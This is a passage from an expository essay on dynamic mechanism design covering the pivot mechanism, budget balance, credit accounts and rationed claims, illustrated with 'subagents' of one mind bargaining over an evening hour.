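If there were only one hour to allocate, an auction in which the winner pays the highest losing bid would charge the first subagent 6, because the second task would never happen. In the queue, the second task happens a day later and loses a tenth of its value, so the first subagent pays only for the delay it causes. In general, a subagent pays (1 − δ) times the discounted value of all the tasks behind it. With δ = 0.5, the first payment would be 3.75. It approaches 6 as δ falls to zero and 0 as δ rises to one.

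A delay can hurt the others even when nobody receives anything. *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, a survey by Bergemann and Välimäki (2017), gives an example with one good that the planner can allocate only once. Suppose the good is a free day, which is certainly worth 0.6 to the work subagent. The music subagent will learn tomorrow whether the day is worth 1 or 0 to it, with equal odds. With δ = 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.72, which is more than the 0.6 from giving work the day at once. Tonight work pays 0.05 and music pays 0.06, although neither has the day yet, because each is delaying the other, which would otherwise have received the day immediately.

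In the queue of three tasks, the subagents could reach the same payments by bidding for each evening's hour. If the second subagent loses tonight, it will win tomorrow and pay 0.30. Its net gain of 5.70 tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 5.70 = 5.13 tonight, so it bids at most 6 − 5.13 = 0.87 tonight. The first subagent outbids it and pays 0.87.

But bidding fails in a slightly different case, which Bergemann and Välimäki worked out in a supplement to the 2010 paper. Suppose the first subagent has a new task worth 10 every evening, while the second has a single task worth 6. The efficient choice is never to serve the second, so the pivot mechanism charges the first 0.60 an evening for keeping it waiting. In a nightly auction, the second would bid up to 6 every evening, because it would never get the hour otherwise. The first could win every time and keep 4 an evening after paying, for a total of 40.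 Or it could let the second win once and then get the hour free every evening, for a total of 90. It would choose to let the second win, which lowers the total value from 100 to 96.

### Why honesty is the best reply

Suppose a party lies tonight and is honest from tomorrow on, while the others are honest throughout. It gets its value from tonight's decision, minus the payment, plus its marginal contribution from tomorrow. Substituting the payment formula turns this into

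(the value to everyone of tonight's decision, followed by the best plan) − W₋ᵢ.

The last term depends only on the other parties' types, so a lie can change only the first term. An honest report leads the planner to the decision that maximizes that term. A single lie therefore never helps, and when payoffs are discounted and bounded, this implies that no series of lies helps either.

If the subagent with the task worth 10 claimed the task was worth 5, it would go second and pay only 0.30. But its payoff in tonight's terms would fall from 9.13 to 0.9 × 9.70 = 8.73. If the subagent with the task worth 3 claimed 7, it would move up to the second evening and pay 0.60 for delaying the task worth 6. Its payoff would fall from 2.43 to 2.16.

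This argument doesn't depend on the probabilities of the others' current types. Honesty is best whatever those types are, so a subagent that sees the other reports before making its own still has no reason to lie. Lamba found that two traders can't have this guarantee if their payments must balance every evening.

Bergemann and Välimäki call the property periodic ex post incentive compatibility. "Ex post" means that a party would still choose honesty after learning everyone's types, and "periodic" limits this to types up to the current period. For example, the music subagent might honestly report that tonight's practice is worth a great deal, pay for the hour, and learn tomorrow that the concert is off. It would then wish it had claimed less, but even if it had known everyone's types tonight, it would have had no reason to do so.

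The guarantee is weaker than in the one-period version of the mechanism, where honesty is best even if the others lie. According to the 2017 survey, that stronger guarantee does not generally hold over time. Another party's lies tomorrow may depend on what a subagent reports tonight, and the planner will then no longer choose the best plan tomorrow. The planner must also know the transition probabilities, because both W and W₋ᵢ are forecasts. A planner who is wrong about how fast the music subagent loses interest will choose the wrong plan and charge the wrong prices.

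### No long-term promises

The planner has to honour only the payments it announces for the current period. These depend only on current reports, so it owes nothing from earlier periods. A planner who wants the largest total value has no reason to abandon the plan later, because what remains of the best plan is still optimal in each later period. The parties don't have to commit to staying either, since each always expects at least as much from staying as from leaving.

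Bergemann and Välimäki note that the best contract for a seller who wants to maximise revenue depends critically on the seller's ability to commit. If a buyer reveals a high value, the seller is tempted to charge that buyer more from then on. In the pivot mechanism, by contrast, a party's past reports can't raise its price, because the charge reflects only what the others lose.

Entry fees make promises necessary again, because a party that pays a large fee tonight relies on the planner to make the later payments that justify it. *On budget balance of the dynamic pivot mechanism* (Yoon, 2015) adds such fees to the pivot payments and assumes that the mechanism can commit to all future transfers.

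Other payment schedules would give the same incentives, for example one that collects tonight's charge next week with interest. Bergemann and Välimäki rule these out with a condition they call *efficient exit*, which requires that a party neither pay nor receive anything once it can no longer affect any present or future decision. They proved that the pivot mechanism is the only efficient mechanism that satisfies this condition while keeping honesty and participation worthwhile after every history, provided each party's possible types are diverse enough. These must include a type that will never value anything again and, for every decision and every amount, a type that values only that decision, by that amount, and only tonight.

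The first subagent in the queue must pay exactly 0.87 tonight, the amount the others lose from the delay, because it may care only about tonight. Suppose it paid 0.50 tonight and the remaining 0.37 later. A subagent that valued tonight's hour at 0.70 and nothing afterwards would take the hour, pay 0.50 and leave before the rest was due, although the others would lose more than it gained. If the planner instead charged 1.20 tonight and refunded part of it later, a subagent that valued tonight's hour at 1 and nothing afterwards would refuse, although it should get the hour because it would gain more than the others would lose.

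### When a party can take the hour with it

The mechanism never runs a deficit in the queue because when a subagent leaves, the others can still do everything they could do before. Bergemann and Välimäki include this assumption in their definition of a party's outside option, which is whatever the party would get if the planner followed the best plan for the others. The full group can always follow that plan too, so W is at least W₋ᵢ plus what party i would get from it. A party's marginal contribution is therefore never below its outside option.

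This reasoning fails if one subagent owns the hour. In the earlier example, the hour is worth 0.4 to the work subagent and 0.7 to the music subagent on a given evening. If nobody owns it, music gets the hour and pays 0.4 to the planner, while work gets nothing and pays nothing. If work owns the hour, music can't have it without work's consent, so each one's marginal contribution is the whole gain of 0.3. The payments are then the same as in the Groves scheme. Music still pays 0.4, but work receives 0.7, so the planner loses 0.3. This difference comes only from the change in work's outside option, since the values, the decision and music's payment are the same in both cases.

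With uniform values, the planner collects an average of 1/3 per evening when nobody owns the hour. If each subagent owns half, as in Loertscher and Marx's analysis, an efficient mechanism can leave a surplus of at most 1/12 on a single evening. If work owns the whole hour, the planner runs a deficit of at least 1/6. The planner could avoid the deficit by ignoring work's habitual claim, but work would then do worse on many evenings than if it had kept the hour. If work can enforce its claim, it will refuse to take part.

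Yoon traces the difference to the effect each party has on the others. In an auction, a bidder's presence can only harm its rivals, so every payment is positive or zero. In trade, each side creates value for the other, so the mechanism generally has to pay them. The same happens whenever several parties must act together to achieve anything, as in Wentworth's committee, where a change needs everyone's consent.

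The pivot mechanism therefore doesn't overturn Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem by itself. Bergemann and Välimäki note in their survey that it often raises the most money of any efficient mechanism that keeps reports honest and participation voluntary. When it does and still runs a deficit, no such mechanism can balance its budget. The exception is a relationship in which every type expects to gain later, because the planner can then add entry fees like Skrzypacz and Toikka's.

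*Dynamic mechanism design* (Yoon, 2021) works through the simplest case, with two evenings, no discounting and uniform values. If both parties draw new values on the second evening, a fee of 1/6 from each exactly covers the total deficit of 1/3. If the values stay the same, no fee is possible and the deficit remains.

Persistence is much more damaging when the horizon is short. In another of Yoon's examples, each value is either 0 or 1, and it stays the same overnight with probability α. Over two evenings, the fees cover the deficit only if α is at most 1/2, so they fall short if values have any tendency to persist. If the evenings continue forever, the condition is δ ≥ 1/(3 − 2α), which sufficiently patient parties can meet for any α below 1. At α = 0.9, the cutoff for δ is about 0.83. The condition matches Skrzypacz and Toikka's formula, because half of all redraws here return the old value.

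Yoon (2015) proved a general version for any finite number of parties and types. Entry fees balance the budget in expectation if the parties are patient enough, if every combination of types can eventually lead to every other, and if the types don't move in a fixed cycle. The proof allows one party's type to depend on another's but assumes that decisions don't affect how types change.

This result conflicts with the conditions for uniqueness. Bergemann and Välimäki's diverse types include one that will never value anything again, and a claimant of that type would pay no entry fee. Yoon shows that entry fees can't balance the pivot mechanism's budget in trade if the claimant might start as that type and the holder might start permanently at its highest value. Balance may still be possible if neither party can start in such a state and the risk of entering one later is small.

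### Who works out the plan

Bergemann and Välimäki's planner computes the best plan for everyone and then, for each party, the best plan without that party. If there is no outside planner, the parties have to compute these plans themselves. Cavallo, Parkes and Singh (2006), in *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State*, propose a way to divide the work when the plan serves one party at a time and the others' types don't change while they wait. In such problems each party can compute its Gittins index from its own type alone, and the best plan always serves the party with the highest index. The index is the highest average value per evening that a party can offer over a stretch of use, if the stretch can end whenever things go badly.

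Suppose the hour is always worth 0.95 to work and 0.6 to exercise. To music, it is always worth either 1 or 0, with equal odds, and one hour of practice will reveal which. With δ = 0.9, music's index is about 0.91, well above its expected value of 0.5, because practice can stop after one hour if it turns out to be worth 0. Work still has the highest index, so it gets the hour.

Setting work's payment requires knowing what the others would do without it. They would try music first and switch to exercise if music proved worthless, a plan worth 7.70. Giving work tonight's hour delays that plan by one evening, so work pays a tenth of the plan's value, 0.77. That is more than either of the others expects tonight's hour to be worth, because it includes the value of being able to switch. With only two parties, there is nothing to switch to, and Bergemann and Välimäki show that the winner pays the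 other's current expected value.

Work can't be allowed to compute this charge, because it would gain by understating the charge. In Cavallo, Parkes and Singh's scheme, the planner finds the highest index among the others and simulates what would have happened if that party had been served. It keeps a separate set of simulated histories for each party's charge. Its main role is to organise the others' computations.

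In a mind with only two subagents, each one's charge would depend on information from the other. That is safe if the payment goes to somebody else, but a subagent that both supplies the information and collects the payment has a reason to exaggerate.

### Who keeps the payments

Efficiency, as Bergemann and Välimäki define it, counts only the value of the decisions, so it is the same whether a planner who isn't one of the parties keeps the payments or destroys them. Losing the payments can still matter a great deal to the parties. In the queue of tasks, the payments come to 1.14 in first-evening terms, about 6% of the plan's value. The share is larger when two subagents draw new uniform values every evening and compete for an unowned hour. Efficient use is then worth 2/3 on average, and the winner pays an average of 1/3. If the subagents never get those credits back, they keep only 1/3 between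 them, less than the 1/2 they would average by tossing a coin for the hour.

The subagents can't simply share the credits. Suppose music values the hour at 0.7, work values it at 0.4, and each gets back half of whatever the winner pays. Work will lose the hour anyway, so it can claim 0.6 and raise its refund from 0.2 to 0.3. In *Efficiency and Redistribution in Dynamic Mechanism Design*, Cavallo showed that a mechanism is both efficient and honest in this ex post sense only if it belongs to the dynamic Groves class. Yoon (2020), in *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains*, writes each party's payoff in this class as W minus a term that its own report can't affect, which is W₋ᵢ for the pivot mechanism. Each subagent's refund must therefore depend only on what the others report.

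Cavallo's *A tutorial on Dynamic Mechanism Design* describes one such refund. For each of n parties, the planner finds the smallest revenue that party could have caused, given the others' reports, and pays that party 1/n of the amount. In a single auction among parties with values of 10, 6 and 3 credits, the winner pays 6. The first and second parties could each have lowered the revenue to 3, but the third could not have lowered it below 6. They get back 1, 1 and 2 credits, so the planner returns 4 of the 6 credits without weakening anyone's incentive to report honestly.

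With only two parties, this refund is always zero, because either could have cut the revenue to zero by reporting no interest in the hour. Two subagents that want to keep every credit between them need a different rule, such as the balanced team mechanism, under which honesty is each one's best choice only on average over the other's possible types.

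## Balancing payments without an outside treasury

Two subagents that share a mind may have no planner to collect their payments and no fund to cover a shortfall, in which case whatever one pays, the other must receive. The dynamic pivot mechanism doesn't meet this requirement, because it collects more credits than it pays out when neither subagent owns the hour, and too few when one does. *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2007; final version 2013) constructs payments that balance. The paper's balanced team mechanism pays each party the change that its report causes in the others' expected payoffs, and the others fund that payment.

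### Why the one-period scheme fails

By 1979, economists had a way to balance payments for a single decision without an outside treasury. In the scheme of Arrow, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, each party pays for the effect its report has on the others, averaged over their possible types. The payment depends only on that party's own report, so another party can collect it without gaining any reason to lie. But the scheme doesn't ensure that everyone wants to take part.

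When one decision follows another, a party can learn about the others before it reports. An example from Athey and Segal, applied to the two subagents, shows the difficulty. On each of two evenings, work can give up any amount of time to music. Giving up x hours costs work x²/(2s), where s is its flexibility, a number between 0 and 1 that only work knows. An hour is worth 1 to music on the first evening and m on the second, and music learns m between the two evenings. The efficient plan gives music s hours on the first evening and s × m hours on the second, so music can infer s from the first evening before it reports m.

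Suppose s is uniform, so it averages 1/2. Under the efficient plan, the second evening costs work sm²/2, and the one-period scheme charges music the average of this, m²/4. Take s = 0.8 and m = 1. If music is honest, it gets 0.8 hours, pays 0.25 and gains 0.55. But music already knows that work is more flexible than average, so a higher claim gets it more time than the charge accounts for. Its best claim is m = 1.6, which gets it 1.28 hours for a charge of 0.64, and it gains 0.64. That time costs work 1.02 instead of 0.40, and the total gain falls from 0.40 to 0.26. If work were less flexible than average, music would understate m instead.

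The obvious correction is to charge music the actual cost, using the s that work reported. Music then reports honestly whatever work reports. But work collects this charge, which rises with its reported s. Work would do best to report one and a half times its true flexibility, because the extra compensation would outweigh what it loses by giving up more time.

### Paying for the change in the forecast

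Athey and Segal also start from the actual cost, but they subtract what everybody expected it to be before music reported. Music pays work

s(m² − E[m²])/2.

The subtracted part doesn't depend on m, so music still has the right incentive. If m is uniform between 0 and 2, E[m²] is 4/3. With s = 0.8, music pays 0.37 when m is 1.5 and receives 0.43 when m is 0.5. The payment averages zero over all values of m, whatever s work reports, because s only scales a quantity whose average is zero. Work can't raise the amount it expects to collect by misreporting s, so it can receive what music pays and pay what music receives without gaining a reason to lie.

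The general rule compares two forecasts. Let γᵢ be the others' total expected payoff just after party i's latest report, minus the same expectation just before it. Both forecasts assume that everyone is honest and that the group follows the efficient plan. With n parties, each of the others pays an equal share of γᵢ, so party i receives

γᵢ − (the sum of the other parties' γ)/(n − 1)

in each period, and all the payments sum to zero.

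If party i reports honestly, γᵢ averages zero, whatever the others have reported. A good forecast already accounts for what people expect to learn, so news doesn't change it on average. False reports by the others change where the forecast starts, but party i's news still doesn't shift it on average, because party i's type moves independently of theirs.

The payments must also make each party want to be honest over the whole relationship. With two parties, the forecast of music's total payoff changes when either work or music reports, and these changes add up to music's actual payoff minus the first forecast. Work is paid the changes that its own reports cause. If music is honest, the changes caused by music's reports average zero, so the payments work receives add up, on average, to music's payoff minus a constant. The payments work makes for music's reports also average zero. Work therefore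 ends up, on average, with the total payoff of both subagents minus a constant, and it can do no better than tell the truth.

The same reasoning covers actions that nobody else can see and decisions that change later types. If the gain in total payoff from an hour of private practice outweighs the burden on music, music will practise without supervision. The argument assumes that each party's payoff depends only on its own information and that one party's private information does not help predict another's.

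### The balanced scheme for the evening hour

In the standard example, work holds the hour, and both values are uniform and new every evening. If the claimant reports v, the holder loses the hour whenever c is below v, which costs it v²/2 on average. If the holder reports c, the claimant expects an hour worth (1 − c²)/2 on average. Subtracting the prior forecasts and combining the two payments leaves a simple rule. Every evening, the claimant pays the holder

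(v² − c²)/2,

and a negative amount means that the holder pays the claimant. With v = 0.7 and c = 0.4, the claimant gets the hour and pays 0.165.

These payments average zero, so the holder would give up many of its hours with no net compensation on average. A flat payment of 1/4 from the claimant to the holder each evening corrects this without affecting honesty and gives each subagent half the gains from trade, or 1/12 per evening.

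The two subagents can also enforce this arrangement themselves if their discount factor δ is at least 0.9 and cooperation ends for good as soon as either refuses a payment or keeps an hour it should hand over. At δ = 0.9, each expects 0.75 credits from later evenings. The holder loses the most in one evening when both values are close to 1, because it may have to hand over an hour worth 1 for only 0.25. This loss of 0.75 exactly equals what it would give up by refusing. The claimant never loses more than 0.25 in an evening.

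Athey and Segal's general result requires patient parties and types that keep changing among finitely many values. A type that lasts ten evenings on average can shift the other party's prospects by only about ten evenings' worth of hours, however patient the parties are. This limits tonight's payment, while the value of staying in the relationship keeps growing as δ approaches 1. If a type never changed, one report would affect every later evening, and the payment could grow as fast as the value of staying.

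Parties that cannot leave after the first evening don't need to be that patient. Lamba notes that Skrzypacz and Toikka's arrangement for such parties uses Athey and Segal's technique to balance the payments.

### Three or more parties

In larger groups, honest reporting can be fragile. *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Csóka, 2021) gives an example, adapted here to three subagents. A proposed change to the evening schedule would be worth 4 credits to each of the work and music subagents if it suits that subagent and 1 if it doesn't, and it would cost the sleep subagent 6. The change is worth making only if it suits both work and music. Over several rounds, work and music each learn more about how likely the change is to suit them, and report that probability.

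A higher probability from work makes the change more likely, and the change would cost music and sleep 2 credits between them. Work therefore pays to raise its probability and receives a refund for lowering it. The price per unit is twice the probability that music reported in the previous round, so work can raise its probability when the price is low and lower it when the price is high. If work and music both report 1 in one round and 0 in the next, and keep alternating, each raises its probability when the price is zero and lowers it when the price is 2. Each receives 2 credits every second round, and sleep funds half of each payment.

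Work and music don't have to agree on this in advance. Once music reports 0, work can raise its probability for free and may be able to sell later, so it loses nothing by trying. Honest reporting is still an equilibrium if everyone believes the latest reports are the best available information about the others. But Csóka argues that if work might know even slightly more about music than music last reported, no equilibrium stays close to honest reporting. The mechanism also assumes that everyone knows the parties' starting types, which Csóka finds unrealistic.

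Csóka's fix processes each round's reports one at a time and measures each against those already made. Whoever gains from a report pays the reporter directly, and whoever loses from it receives compensation. An honest party is then guaranteed a particular expected payoff whatever the others do. These guaranteed payoffs add up to the efficient total, so no group of parties can gain by colluding.

If there are two parties and their news never arrives in the same round, the repaired scheme is identical to the original. This is the case in the two-evening example, where music can know s and still report m honestly. In the evening-hour example, both values are new each evening, so the schemes differ. If the holder reports first under the repaired scheme, the claimant will be honest even if it knows c, but the holder still has to report before it can learn v.

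### When one party can see the other's value

The original scheme requires that neither subagent know the other's current value. Suppose music learns that c is 0.4 before it reports. If v is 0.7, music can claim 0.41 and get the hour for almost nothing beyond the flat payment, which saves it 0.165. If v is 0.3, work should keep the hour and music should collect 0.035, but music can again claim 0.41 and get an hour worth 0.3 almost free.

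If the music subagent always knew c, it would take the hour whenever v was above c²/2. On a third of evenings, it would take the hour even though work valued it more. If work kept reporting honestly, total gains would fall to 60% of the maximum, less than the 75% that a fixed price of 1/2 achieves. Knowing c would not give music this advantage under a fixed price, because neither side can change the price.

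Athey and Miller (2007), in *Efficiency in repeated trade with hidden valuations*, therefore require honesty in the pivot mechanism's ex post sense, meaning that honest reporting must be best even for a party that has seen the other's value. They doubt that real institutions can keep parties from spying on each other or delaying their reports. Strict secrecy would be easiest among anonymous traders, but they are unlikely to know how each other's values are distributed, which the weaker kind of honesty also requires. For instance, the rule (v² − c²)/2 makes honesty the claimant's best choice only if the holder's values are uniformly distributed.

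As in Lamba's later model, this stricter requirement rules out efficient trade if payments must sum to zero every evening. Athey and Miller studied values that are new every evening and found that the loss doesn't shrink to zero, however patient the parties are.

The reason is that an efficient scheme of this kind must use the Groves payments plus an extra amount for each party that depends only on the other's report, like the refunds in the pivot mechanism. These extra amounts would have to cancel the Groves deficit of v − c, but one depends only on v and the other only on c.

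Suppose v is 0.8 or 0.4 and c is 0.2 or 0.6. The deficit is 0.6 when v = 0.8 and c = 0.2, and zero when v = 0.4 and c = 0.6, for a total of 0.6. If we swap the values of c, the deficit is 0.2 in each case, for a total of 0.4. Extra amounts that each depend on only v or only c have the same total under both pairings, so they can't cancel the deficits in all four cases.

Promises about later evenings don't solve the problem. If every later evening is efficient, the future gains are fixed, so promising more to one subagent means promising less to the other. The subagents could agree to trade less efficiently in future after certain reports, but that destroys some of the gains. Athey and Miller searched numerically for the best compromise under many distributions. Often they found nothing better than the same fixed price every evening, and in other cases the best arrangement was only slightly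 better. With uniform values, a fixed price of 1/2 is best, so two subagents with δ = 0.99 get the same 75% of the gains as two that meet only once.

This doesn't contradict Athey and Segal, whose parties cannot see each other's current types before they report. Athey and Miller say that under this condition, sufficiently patient parties can trade efficiently with payments that balance every evening. They also describe a second method, based on Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer. At the start of each evening, the holder sells a half share of the hour at a fixed price, and then the two bid for the whole. A patient holder accepts the sale because refusing would end the relationship. The bidding then starts from equal ownership, which Loertscher and Marx found favourable to efficiency. This method also requires that neither party see the other's value first.

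### An account that can run out

Athey and Miller also studied their stricter kind of honesty without requiring payments to balance every evening. With unlimited insurance at fair odds, efficient trade is possible when δ ≥ 1/2. With uniform values, the insurer pays out v − c on each evening with a trade and collects fixed charges totalling 1/6 every evening. The payments balance on average, but the accumulated imbalance is typically about 2.4 credits after 100 evenings and about 24 after 10,000. Athey and Miller proved that it eventually exceeds any finite limit with probability one, so it will eventually exhaust either the traders' wealth or the insurer's.

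The same rule can't work every evening with a limited account. Six evenings in a row without a trade would add a whole credit to the balance, and a long enough run would exceed any upper limit.

A reserve can still greatly increase the gains from trade, as in an example from *No-Regret Learning in Bilateral Trade via Global Budget Balance* (2023). A platform serves a stream of trading pairs. In odd rounds, the good is worth 0 to the seller and 0.49 to the buyer, and in even rounds it is worth 0.51 and 1. No single price lets both kinds of pair trade, so a fixed price achieves only half the possible gains. If the platform instead pays sellers 0.51 and charges buyers 0.49, every pair trades, and the platform loses 0.02 on each trade. To cover these losses, the platform pays the seller nothing in about one round in thirteen, chosen at random. A trade then takes place only if the seller values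 the good at 0, in which case the platform keeps the buyer's full 0.49. The total gains are nearly double those of the best fixed price.

In Athey and Miller's model, two traders share an interest-free credit account whose balance can't go below zero or above a fixed maximum. The terms of trade depend on which of four ranges the balance is in, so that it stays within these limits.

In the lowest range, the traders give up some worthwhile trades so that the account never pays out. In one version, the hour moves only when v exceeds c by at least 1/2. The claimant then pays c + 1/2, the holder receives v − 1/2, and the difference goes into the account. With v = 0.8 and c = 0.2, the claimant pays 0.7, the holder receives 0.3, and the balance rises by 0.4. As in the Groves scheme, neither party's report affects its own price.

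In the two middle ranges, trade is efficient. The account pays out v − c each evening there is a trade and collects fixed charges. In the lower middle range, the charges exceed the average payout, so the balance tends to rise. In the upper middle range, the charges are less than the average payout, so the balance tends to fall. In the highest range, the holder keeps the hour for an evening and the traders withdraw a lump sum.

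The traders expect to do worse in the lower of the two middle ranges, because they will be building up the account there. Each would therefore be tempted to misreport when an honest report would take the balance down into that range. To remove this temptation, the traders make an extra withdrawal when the balance enters the lower range, equal to the present value of what they expect to lose there, and a corresponding extra deposit when it moves back up. These payments are large for patient traders, because even a small loss per evening has a large present value for them. Athey and Miller therefore place the switch between the ranges far from both of the account's limits, where there is room for the payments.

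As δ rises, the two efficient ranges widen roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − δ), while the lowest and highest ranges stay the same size. The account therefore spends less and less time near its limits. In Athey and Miller's simulations with uniform values, it was in the lowest range on 15% of evenings and in the highest on 5% when δ was 0.67. At δ = 0.95, the shares were 2.2% and 0.3%. The simulations gave these results:

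| Arrangement | δ | Share of the possible gains | Average balance, in credits | Highest balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Any | 75% | None | None |
| Four-range account | 0.67 | 90.1% | 1.70 | 2.65 |
| Four-range account | 0.80 | 93.0% | 2.02 | 3.21 |
| Four-range account | 0.90 | 96.7% | 2.81 | 4.65 |
| Four-range account | 0.95 | 98.9% | 4.30 | 7.52 |

Athey and Miller also constructed an account with which the traders never forgo a worthwhile trade. It has only two ranges: in the lower one the traders never make a net withdrawal, and in the upper one they never make a net deposit. With uniform values, this scheme needs a discount factor of at least 0.93 and a larger account than the four-range scheme. It works only if the average gain from trade is large enough relative to the largest possible gain. Athey and Miller suspect that for some distributions, no limited account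 can support full efficiency, however patient the traders are, but they could not prove it. They did prove that one of their two schemes always works if the traders are patient enough, so payoffs can come as close to efficiency as desired.

The account also requires wealth, because the lender breaks even only if the traders start with collateral equal to the average balance in the table. Athey and Miller point out that at δ = 0.67, the relationship is worth 1.97 credits, more than the 1.70 of collateral. But most of that value comes from hours that the holder would have had anyway. The gains from trade are only about 0.46, so the traders need collateral worth nearly four times those gains. At δ = 0.95, they need 4.30 credits of collateral for gains of about 3.3, and the gains don't exceed the collateral until δ is around 0.99.

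Athey and Miller also assume that the traders don't collude, because two who cooperated could withdraw the maximum every evening and leave the lender with the loss. They suggest that the account could instead hold the traders' own savings, which the traders would draw on only when the rules allow. A closed group with no lender would have to use this version, so the work and music subagents would need a stock of credits before they started trading.

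## Cooperation without money: rationed claims and traded favours

The arrangements so far all used credits worth the same to both subagents, but a mind may have no such credits. A subagent then can't pay for the hour it takes. Maximizing the total payoff also stops being a usable goal, because values measured on different scales can't be added. Economists use a weaker standard and call an arrangement *Pareto efficient* if no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off.

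Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved that parties can come close to any Pareto-efficient rule without money if they face the same kind of decision many times. Their method rations claims by letting each party say "this matters a lot to me" only as often as its known distribution of types predicts.

### One strong claim in two evenings

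Suppose each evening's hour is worth either 10 or 1 to each subagent, with equal odds and a new draw every evening. Each subagent measures these values on its own scale, and neither owns the hour by default. If the subagents only have to say how much they want the hour tonight, both will always say 10, and no rule can do better than a coin toss, which gives each an average of 2.75 per evening. If the hour always went to a subagent that valued it at 10, with a coin toss for ties, each would average 3.875.

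Suppose the subagents settle two evenings together, and each must make exactly one strong claim and one weak claim. The stronger claim wins the hour, and a coin toss settles ties. The first evening is worth 10 to work and the second is worth 1. Work believes music is equally likely to make its strong claim on either evening, so a strong claim wins with probability 3/4 and a weak one with probability 1/4. If work is honest, it expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.75 over the two evenings. If it reverses its claims, it expects 3.25. Using its strong claim on one evening means work cannot use it on the other, which deters exaggeration as a payment would.

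When both evenings are worth the same to a subagent, it has to make one false claim and may as well choose the evening at random. This happens half the time, so a quarter of all claims are false. On evenings when only one subagent has an urgent use for the hour, the wrong one gets it a quarter of the time, compared with half the time under a coin toss. Jackson and Sonnenschein found the same halving of errors when two people vote on two questions and each may call only one of them important. They describe a voter's unmet wish in a single vote as "I would like to make trades over my different possible future selves", and a second vote makes those trades possible.

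Over K evenings, each subagent must make K/2 strong claims. It will rarely have exactly K/2 urgent evenings, but the average gap between the number of urgent evenings and K/2 grows only with the square root of K. Over 100 evenings the gap averages about 4, so about 4% of claims are false. Jackson and Sonnenschein conclude that the loss per decision is at most on the order of 1/√K.

The loss can shrink much faster if the rule determines where the false claims go. Suppose music has a quota of five strong claims over ten evenings but only three urgent evenings. It would make the two spare claims at random, sometimes on evenings when work needs the hour. The rule can instead place them on evenings when work doesn't urgently need it. In Jackson and Sonnenschein's example, this means choosing the best allocation that gives each party half of the hours. Cohn's *A note on linked bargaining* refined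 the quota for a buyer and a seller and raised the rate of convergence from polynomial to exponential.

In the hour example, the two versions capture the following shares of the possible improvement over a coin toss.

| Evenings linked | False claims under the plain quota | Improvement, plain quota | Improvement, rule places the false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 19% | 63% | 89% |
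| 6 | 16% | 69% | 94% |
| 20 | 9% | 82% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 4% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

For six evenings, Jackson and Sonnenschein print a figure equivalent to 97% in the last column, but the rule they describe gives 94%.

### Why the quota works in general

The theorem covers any number of possible types and any Pareto-efficient rule that the parties choose in advance. Suppose a party could gain by shuffling its claims, for instance by reporting urgent evenings as ordinary and some ordinary ones as urgent. The others would be no worse off, because they would still face each claim as often as before. Some other rule would be better for this party and no worse for the rest, so the chosen rule would not have been Pareto efficient.

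A party that is as truthful as its quota allows also secures nearly its target payoff whatever the other party does, because the other party must fill a quota too. With two parties, this is enough to show that every equilibrium, not just an honest one, gives payoffs close to the target. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*, found that the published definition of "as truthful as possible" bounded lies too tightly, but the theorem holds with a looser bound, and the fraction of lies still shrinks to zero.

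Larger groups can coordinate how they fill their quotas. In one of Jackson and Sonnenschein's examples, at least seven parties decide on a long series of projects and split the cost of each among those who claim to want it. Each party wants two thirds of the projects. Everyone except the first party claims to want the same two thirds, so the first party must pay the whole cost of any other project it wants. In this equilibrium, the group carries out only 8/9 of the projects, although nearly all are worthwhile. To prevent this coordination, the rule checks whether the parties' claims look independent and replaces suspicious ones with random claims.

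A quota makes honesty worthwhile, but it doesn't compensate a subagent for giving up the hour. If the work subagent owned every hour, it would refuse the quota, because it could average 5.5 per evening by keeping them all and at most 3.875 under the quota. Each subagent needs something to exchange. If each owns half of every hour by habit, each would average 2.75 by refusing, and both gain from the quota.

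They must also accept or reject the series as a whole. If a subagent could withdraw from a single evening after seeing the claims, the loser would always withdraw and keep its half hour, so the quota would achieve nothing. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that partial withdrawal can also undermine bargains with prices. In their example, a seller claims that the items she values are worthless to her and that the worthless ones are valuable. She then withdraws the items she wants to keep and sells the others at an expected price of 4.5 instead of 3, before allowing for the buyer's withdrawals.

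Work and music learn each evening's values only that evening, so they have to use their claims as they go. An honest subagent reports its true value each evening until it has used up one kind of claim. This works if δ is close enough to 1 for the length of the series. With δ = 0.9, a subagent values an hour worth 10 in 22 evenings less than an hour worth 1 tonight, so with a quota for 100 evenings it would use its strong claims too early. Impatient subagents therefore need quotas that cover fewer evenings, but shorter quotas force more false claims.

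People seem to manage at least a loose version of this. Under the storable votes rule, a committee member who abstains on one question can cast two votes on a later one. Jackson and Sonnenschein cite 2003 experiments by Casella and Palfrey in which participants used their stored votes well enough to do somewhat better than under ordinary voting. The rule they tested lets members pile votes onto one question. Jackson and Sonnenschein argue that their own, stricter quota makes good strategies easier to find and the outcome more efficient.

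### Testing claims when values persist

A quota checks only how often a subagent makes each claim. That is enough when values are new every evening, but when they persist, one subagent can use the other's last claim to predict its next. Escobar and Toikka (2013), in *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information*, give an example that applies to the two subagents. Suppose the hour is worth 4 or 2 to work and 3 or 1 to music. Each value stays the same overnight with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. Under the chosen rule, music gets the hour only when it claims 3 and work claims 2.

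If both are honest, music gets the hour on a quarter of evenings, always when the hour is worth 3 to it, so music's average payoff is 0.75 per evening. But music can ignore its own value and claim 3 whenever work claimed 2 the evening before. This still meets music's quota because work claims 2 half of the time. Work usually repeats its previous claim, so music gets the hour on 45% of evenings. Those hours are worth only 2 to music on average, but its payoff rises to 0.90 per evening, while work's falls from 2.5 to 2.1.

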